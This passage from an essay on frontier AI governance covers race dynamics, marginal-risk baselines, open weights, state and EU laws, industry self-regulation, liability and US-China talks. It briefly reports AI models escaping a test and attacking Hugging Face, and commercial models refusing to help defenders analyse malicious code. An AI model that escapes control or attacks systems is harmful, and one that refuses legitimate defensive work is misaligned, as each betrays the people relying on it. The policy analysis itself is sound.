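The rule would have limited the careful developers to 55 before the first round. By the end of the third, one of them has kept its promise and still published a model that scores 70. The least cautious developer raised the limit for everyone, and the others then raised it further in small steps. Williams and colleagues warn of both effects, a sudden drop in standards after one company defects and a gradual one that nobody notices.

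Having more developers speeds up gradual increases in risk. If each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the last, and developers always use the whole allowance, four releases in a year raise the risk by 46 per cent, and twelve releases more than triple it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises this problem as an objection to using existing models as a baseline, especially for open weights.

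A reckless developer can use its competitors' recklessness as an excuse. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, gives the example of three developers that each independently pose an 80 per cent risk. Together they pose a 99.2 per cent risk, but any two of them would still pose a 96 per cent risk, so each could truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points.

Safety standards can start to slip before any company releases a model. The exception for competitors in Anthropic's earlier policy applied even if the other company was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already warned that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect others to.

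A company also can't easily tell whether a competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic was not sure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Even if a company judges a competitor correctly, that may not justify weakening its own safeguards. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. OpenAI promised to stay "more protective than the other AI developer", but a company that always stays only slightly more protective than the least careful developer will weaken its safeguards whenever that developer does.

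A fixed red line prevents part of this. In the table, the limit of 67 blocks the third release regardless of what competitors have done. But the limit has to apply to every model to have this effect, and a competitor's release can exempt a DeepSeek model from red-line analysis.

A fixed line also does not restrain developers that never adopted it. If the careless developer had published a model scoring 80 in the first round, the others would still have to stop at 67 while anyone could download the more dangerous model. Those developers would lose customers for little benefit to the public, and their managers would face pressure to move the line. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

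Few companies have set risk limits that outsiders could hold them to anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that others could verify. A more modest remedy is to keep the comparison but hold its baseline constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts baselines that include the latest models with one that stops at, say, the technology of 2023. If developers in the example reported the increase from the original baseline, the third-round model would count as adding 20 points instead of five.

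### Why more competitors may each take more risk

So far we have treated each developer's carefulness as fixed, but competition may change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

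A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The risk of disaster also rises slightly, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The teams settle where the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1.

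When μ and e both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 92 per cent for twelve. Each extra competitor makes a team less likely to win, so the team has less to lose by being careless.

Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win. When the relative importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity between teams (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. When μ is 1 and enmity is unchanged, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 56 per cent to 72 per cent.

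Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's abilities. AI companies are far from that situation, since they publish test scores with every release.

The model probably exaggerates the pressure on real companies, because it has one race with one winner and no regulators, customers or worried employees. But it also leaves out a danger that the earlier calculation includes, since developers that trail the leaders release AI models too and can do harm with them. If competition also makes each developer less careful, p rises along with n, and the total grows faster than in the simple formula.

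### What openness contributes

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. That would leave fewer careless developers, but also put powerful AI in fewer hands. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to leaving the strongest systems with a few companies, Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Stoica also doubts that American restrictions would keep similar models away from malicious people elsewhere.

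Open weights let outsiders check a model without the developer's permission. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study how AI could carry out attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence. Open models are also often cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The low price helps criminals as much as it helps a hospital's security staff.

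Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

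Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can install a new model during a crisis. The Hugging Face case supports giving trusted defenders less restricted closed models as much as it supports publishing weights for everyone.

### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that trying to permanently stop the spread of dangerous capabilities is a mistake. She notes that reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, but matching last year's best model gets much cheaper as methods improve and chips get faster. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

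Controls on a given capability therefore have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. She proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which society can strengthen its defences. For cyberattacks, this means securing power grids and hospitals and building better defensive tools. For biological threats, it means screening DNA orders, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment.

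On this view, a leader's restraint is valuable even if it gains only a few months, because the leader can give its strongest model to defenders in that time. Something like this happened in 2026, when the search of Microsoft's products with Anthropic's Mythos and the record batch of fixes in July both came before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 was an early test of how well the world had prepared. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that it had reached Mythos's level. More than a month after its release, he saw little sign of disaster and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but not a different kind of danger. A wave of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026)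 largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

The wave of reported flaws is ambiguous evidence, and a couple of months is a short time to judge from. Defenders publish the flaws they find while attackers keep theirs secret, so a rise in reports may mean that defenders are working harder. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

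A published fix does not protect people until they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and worked out how to attack the flaws those fixes repaired. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website. But a defender who has months to prepare for a new model may have only days to distribute each fix.

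Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if progress is very fast or several new dangers arrive together. She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with others misusing new weapons but none with machines smarter than humans.

Biological threats may be the hardest to prepare for in time. A software company can release a fix in days, while vaccines and laboratory rules take much longer. The new US policy on DNA screening takes full effect about eleven months after publication, which is longer than any of the estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

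## Rules that would bind developers who never made a promise

A leading company's restraint may delay a dangerous capability by a few months, but it doesn't oblige the next developer to be careful. Laws, industry bodies, insurers and business partners can put pressure on companies that never made a safety promise. Inspection worked in American nuclear power largely because there were few operators, each stood to lose from the others' accidents, and a regulator could close their plants. AI also has few leading developers, but they are only partly exposed to the consequences of each other's accidents, and regulators have only some of the power needed to shut them down. Outside pressure is hardest to apply to a foreign developer that publishes its model weights.

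### Laws in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the first American law on frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It classes these developers as large if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates may include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, so a start-up with a rich backer could count as large.

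Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Smaller developers above the computing threshold don't need a framework, but for each new model they must publish a report covering its intended uses and any restrictions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation during discussion of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The lower figure is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

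New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has much the same thresholds. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. Developers whose models exceed it must assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey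 the Act and show in some other way that it does.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same group | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that are available in the EU |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | From 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
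| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Foreign open-weight developers | Not exempt, but a state would struggle to collect a fine abroad | Same difficulty | Covered if they make the model available in the EU |

The European fine is the only one likely to worry a large company. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to test it, and order a developer to withdraw it from the market. The power to order a withdrawal comes closest to the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge.

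All three laws may miss developers that catch up to the leaders using less computation. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models have probably used more, but because catching up takes less and less computation, a fixed threshold will tend to catch the first developer to reach a capability and miss later ones. The Commission can extend the strictest duties to a model below the European threshold if the model is capable enough, while California would have to amend its law.

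A developer can also try to leave a market through its licence terms. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the European Union, Britain and South Korea. This may protect Tencent from European regulators, but people in Europe can still download the weights from public websites.

### From a promise to a legal duty

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than its reputation. SB 53 added a fine but still left most of the rules to the company. The reasoning, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it, is that companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence about risks for later laws to use.

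Under SB 53, a large developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from withdrawing its promise to pause.

The first serious dispute under SB 53 involves OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published the Frontier Governance Framework that the law requires, which is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised in it to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused it of at least three violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law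 with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that the framework does not cover loss of control, the danger OpenAI's models had shown in July when they broke out of a test. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The state does not seem to have brought a public case, so it is unclear whether a company can satisfy the law by following a different document from the one it published.

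The law's reporting rule also did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell below the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. The European code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is hurt. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

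Making frameworks binding could discourage companies from promising much. If xAI had put its limit on lying into a framework under SB 53 and then released a model that exceeded it, the state could have fined the company, while a competitor that had promised only to take honesty into account would not have risked a fine. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to leave numbers out of its framework and publish its more ambitious goals elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

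OpenAI's legally required framework covers more types of risk than its voluntary one, even though the two look like a separation of this kind. The required framework's four categories match those in the European code, so European rules probably explain the difference. If so, regulators can prevent companies from promising too little by setting the minimum themselves. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate in September to let the government set binding standards instead.

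### An AI version of FINRA

An industry body could write more detailed rules than a legislature and change them faster. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers have to join and pay for it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

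On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and experts would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan.

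In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought these demands excessive. The White House was already reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The companies had a practical reason to like the idea, since they could expect more predictable treatment from such a body and some say in its standards.

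The best argument for compulsory membership is that it removes the penalty for being careful. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a company that tests for longer loses customers unless its competitors must do the same. Rival companies that agreed among themselves to delay releases could break antitrust law, but Congress can allow them to coordinate through a supervised body. Thomas would let small rule changes, such as an updated test, take effect at once, and the government would have a set period to reverse them. Larger changes would need public comment and approval within months.

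Thomas would also give every member company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. The body would have perhaps a dozen members, so each would have far more influence than a typical broker has at FINRA. Thomas accepts that the industry might capture the body, but points out that AI companies already influence policy by lobbying in private.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings paid for by the companies being rated, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only outside money would fund the work of deciding what counts as safe. They also want to tie each company's funding to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. This would fix one weakness of today's outside tests, which is that they depend on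 each company's permission.

They also raise two problems that brokers' inspectors don't have. The body would hold information about every leading company's unreleased models, which would make it a target for spies. Its tests would be less reliable than a check of a broker's accounts, because the science is young and models change between tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest certifying how a company manages and monitors its models, not just one model's score on one day.

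The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that a body with the power to block a model's release might destroy a company's business. Under the Constitution, it says, Congress can't give a private organisation that much power without close government supervision. But close supervision brings appeals and delays, which the industry body was supposed to avoid. Congress tried light supervision with stock exchanges in 1934, leaving them to govern themselves with the SEC ready to step in. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. More recently, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

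Cato would instead set up several small bodies, each covering one kind of risk and supervised by an agency that knows the field. Only the government could block a model. This would limit any one body's power, but Cato admits that it might let a company look for the most lenient examiner. There is also no obvious agency to supervise a body covering a general danger such as loss of control.

Thomas doubts that compliance costs would keep new companies out, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This argument is weaker for developers that catch up a few months later for much less money. He suggests thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending so that the rules don't burden newcomers. But those thresholds could exempt some of the developers least likely to share the pioneers' habits, so the body can't fully spare small entrants and still cover everyone with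 a dangerous model.

A foreign developer of open weights would be mostly out of reach. The review could become a condition of doing business in the United States, but a company that only posts its weights online may do no business there. The body would also lack some of the conditions that helped nuclear inspectors. It would have few members, but they compete hard for customers, and none has to help pay for another's disaster.

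### What the White House and Congress did instead

A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body had circulated inside the administration and stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to supervise the work, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

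The six companies' accord with the White House includes outside audits, which Responsible Care did not require in its first decade. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce the accord. All six companies are American, so it doesn't bind Mistral, DeepSeek or Moonshot. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which newcomers could eventually copy.

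Congress has not filled the gap. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators had been drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). If the federal law were weak, overriding state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

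On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a narrower bill. It would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards, and given the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, saying it gave the board and the department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz also described AI as a race with China. As foreign developers catch up, more politicians may conclude that strict rules for American companies are too risky. But rules that cover all developers also become more valuable as foreign developers catch up.

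### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no safety rule applies. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its models acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face significant and unpredictable legal claims. In October a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

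But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $100 million precaution would halve that risk. The precaution would reduce the expected damage by $500 million, five times its cost. Yet it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $10 million, because the company would be bankrupt after paying $2 billion. A developer worth $200 billion would have to pay for the whole disaster, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by the full $500 million.

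Liability is therefore weaker for small developers, and weakest for foreign ones with no assets that an American court can seize. If a stranger downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it in an attack, a victim faces the added difficulty of showing that the original developer was responsible.

Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can afford the loss and knows which precautions work, because it then has money at stake and can refuse to cover a careless company. But according to Thomas, private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft. A policy of that size would cover 0.5 per cent of the losses in the example above.

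Cyber insurance shows what insurers can achieve with less extreme risks. For decades they did little to improve their customers' security, because their data was poor and quickly went out of date. Thomas reports that they have improved it in recent years, mostly by requiring familiar measures such as a second login check and prompt software updates. Insurers could probably require similar basics from AI developers, including better protection for unreleased weights. They would find it much harder to judge whether a new training method had made a model safe.

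Governments could share losses among developers, as the nuclear industry does, by making all of them contribute when one causes a disaster it can't afford to pay for. That would give careful companies a financial reason to watch careless ones. But a foreign developer could refuse to contribute, and the cost might lead American companies to stop releasing open weights while their foreign competitors continued. Fear of liability after the Cutter case similarly led some manufacturers to stop making vaccines.

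### Hosts, cloud providers and customers

Businesses that distribute or run a model can set conditions even if its developer is abroad. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful posts, after researchers objected, but people had already copied it. Chinese developers can also use Alibaba's similar site, ModelScope. If Hugging Face required a safety report before listing a powerful model, developers that want a wide audience would have a reason to provide one, but a determined person could still find an unlisted model elsewhere.

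Cloud providers have more influence over ordinary business use, because the largest open models need expensive hardware that many companies prefer to rent. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure service in January 2025, it said it had first run its own safety tests on the model, which didn't require DeepSeek's agreement. A cloud company could likewise add filters or refuse to offer a model that failed, much as chemical manufacturers required their distributors to accept inspections. The developer would lose business, but this matters less if it earns little from the cloud company's customers. A criminal group can also run the model on machines it rents or buys itself.

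Large customers could ask for the same evidence before they buy, but they tend to protect themselves first. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 to protect its own systems and data, not because the model might help someone attack others. Bank and hospital managers have similar priorities. Government buyers can also insist on protection for the public, but a later administration can easily drop such a condition, as the White House did when it withdrew its secure-software requirement in January 2026.

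### Talks between the United States and China

Only China's government has direct authority over DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. An agreement between China and the United States could therefore bind developers that American laws can't, and make restraint easier for each country because its main rival would be bound too. Forlini reported in September 2026 that Altman had called on the US government to help arrange a treaty with China to slow AI development.

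The two governments have so far agreed on few details. Axios reported that month that they had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these agreements requires a developer to test a model or withhold its weights.

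The incident channel may be the most useful result for now. Nuclear operators learned from one another's accidents partly because INPO passed on the details, and both countries likewise benefit from a warning that a newly released model can do something dangerous. But nobody outside the two governments can yet tell whether they use the channel, and each government has a reason to keep quiet about flaws it could exploit.

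An agreement limited to open weights would be easier to check than a general slowdown. Once a Chinese company publishes a model, American testers can run it, and Chinese testers can do the same with American models. Each side could therefore prove that the other had allowed a release above an agreed limit, but by then people would have copied the weights. To prevent the release, a rival or an inspector both sides trust would have to test the model before it was published.
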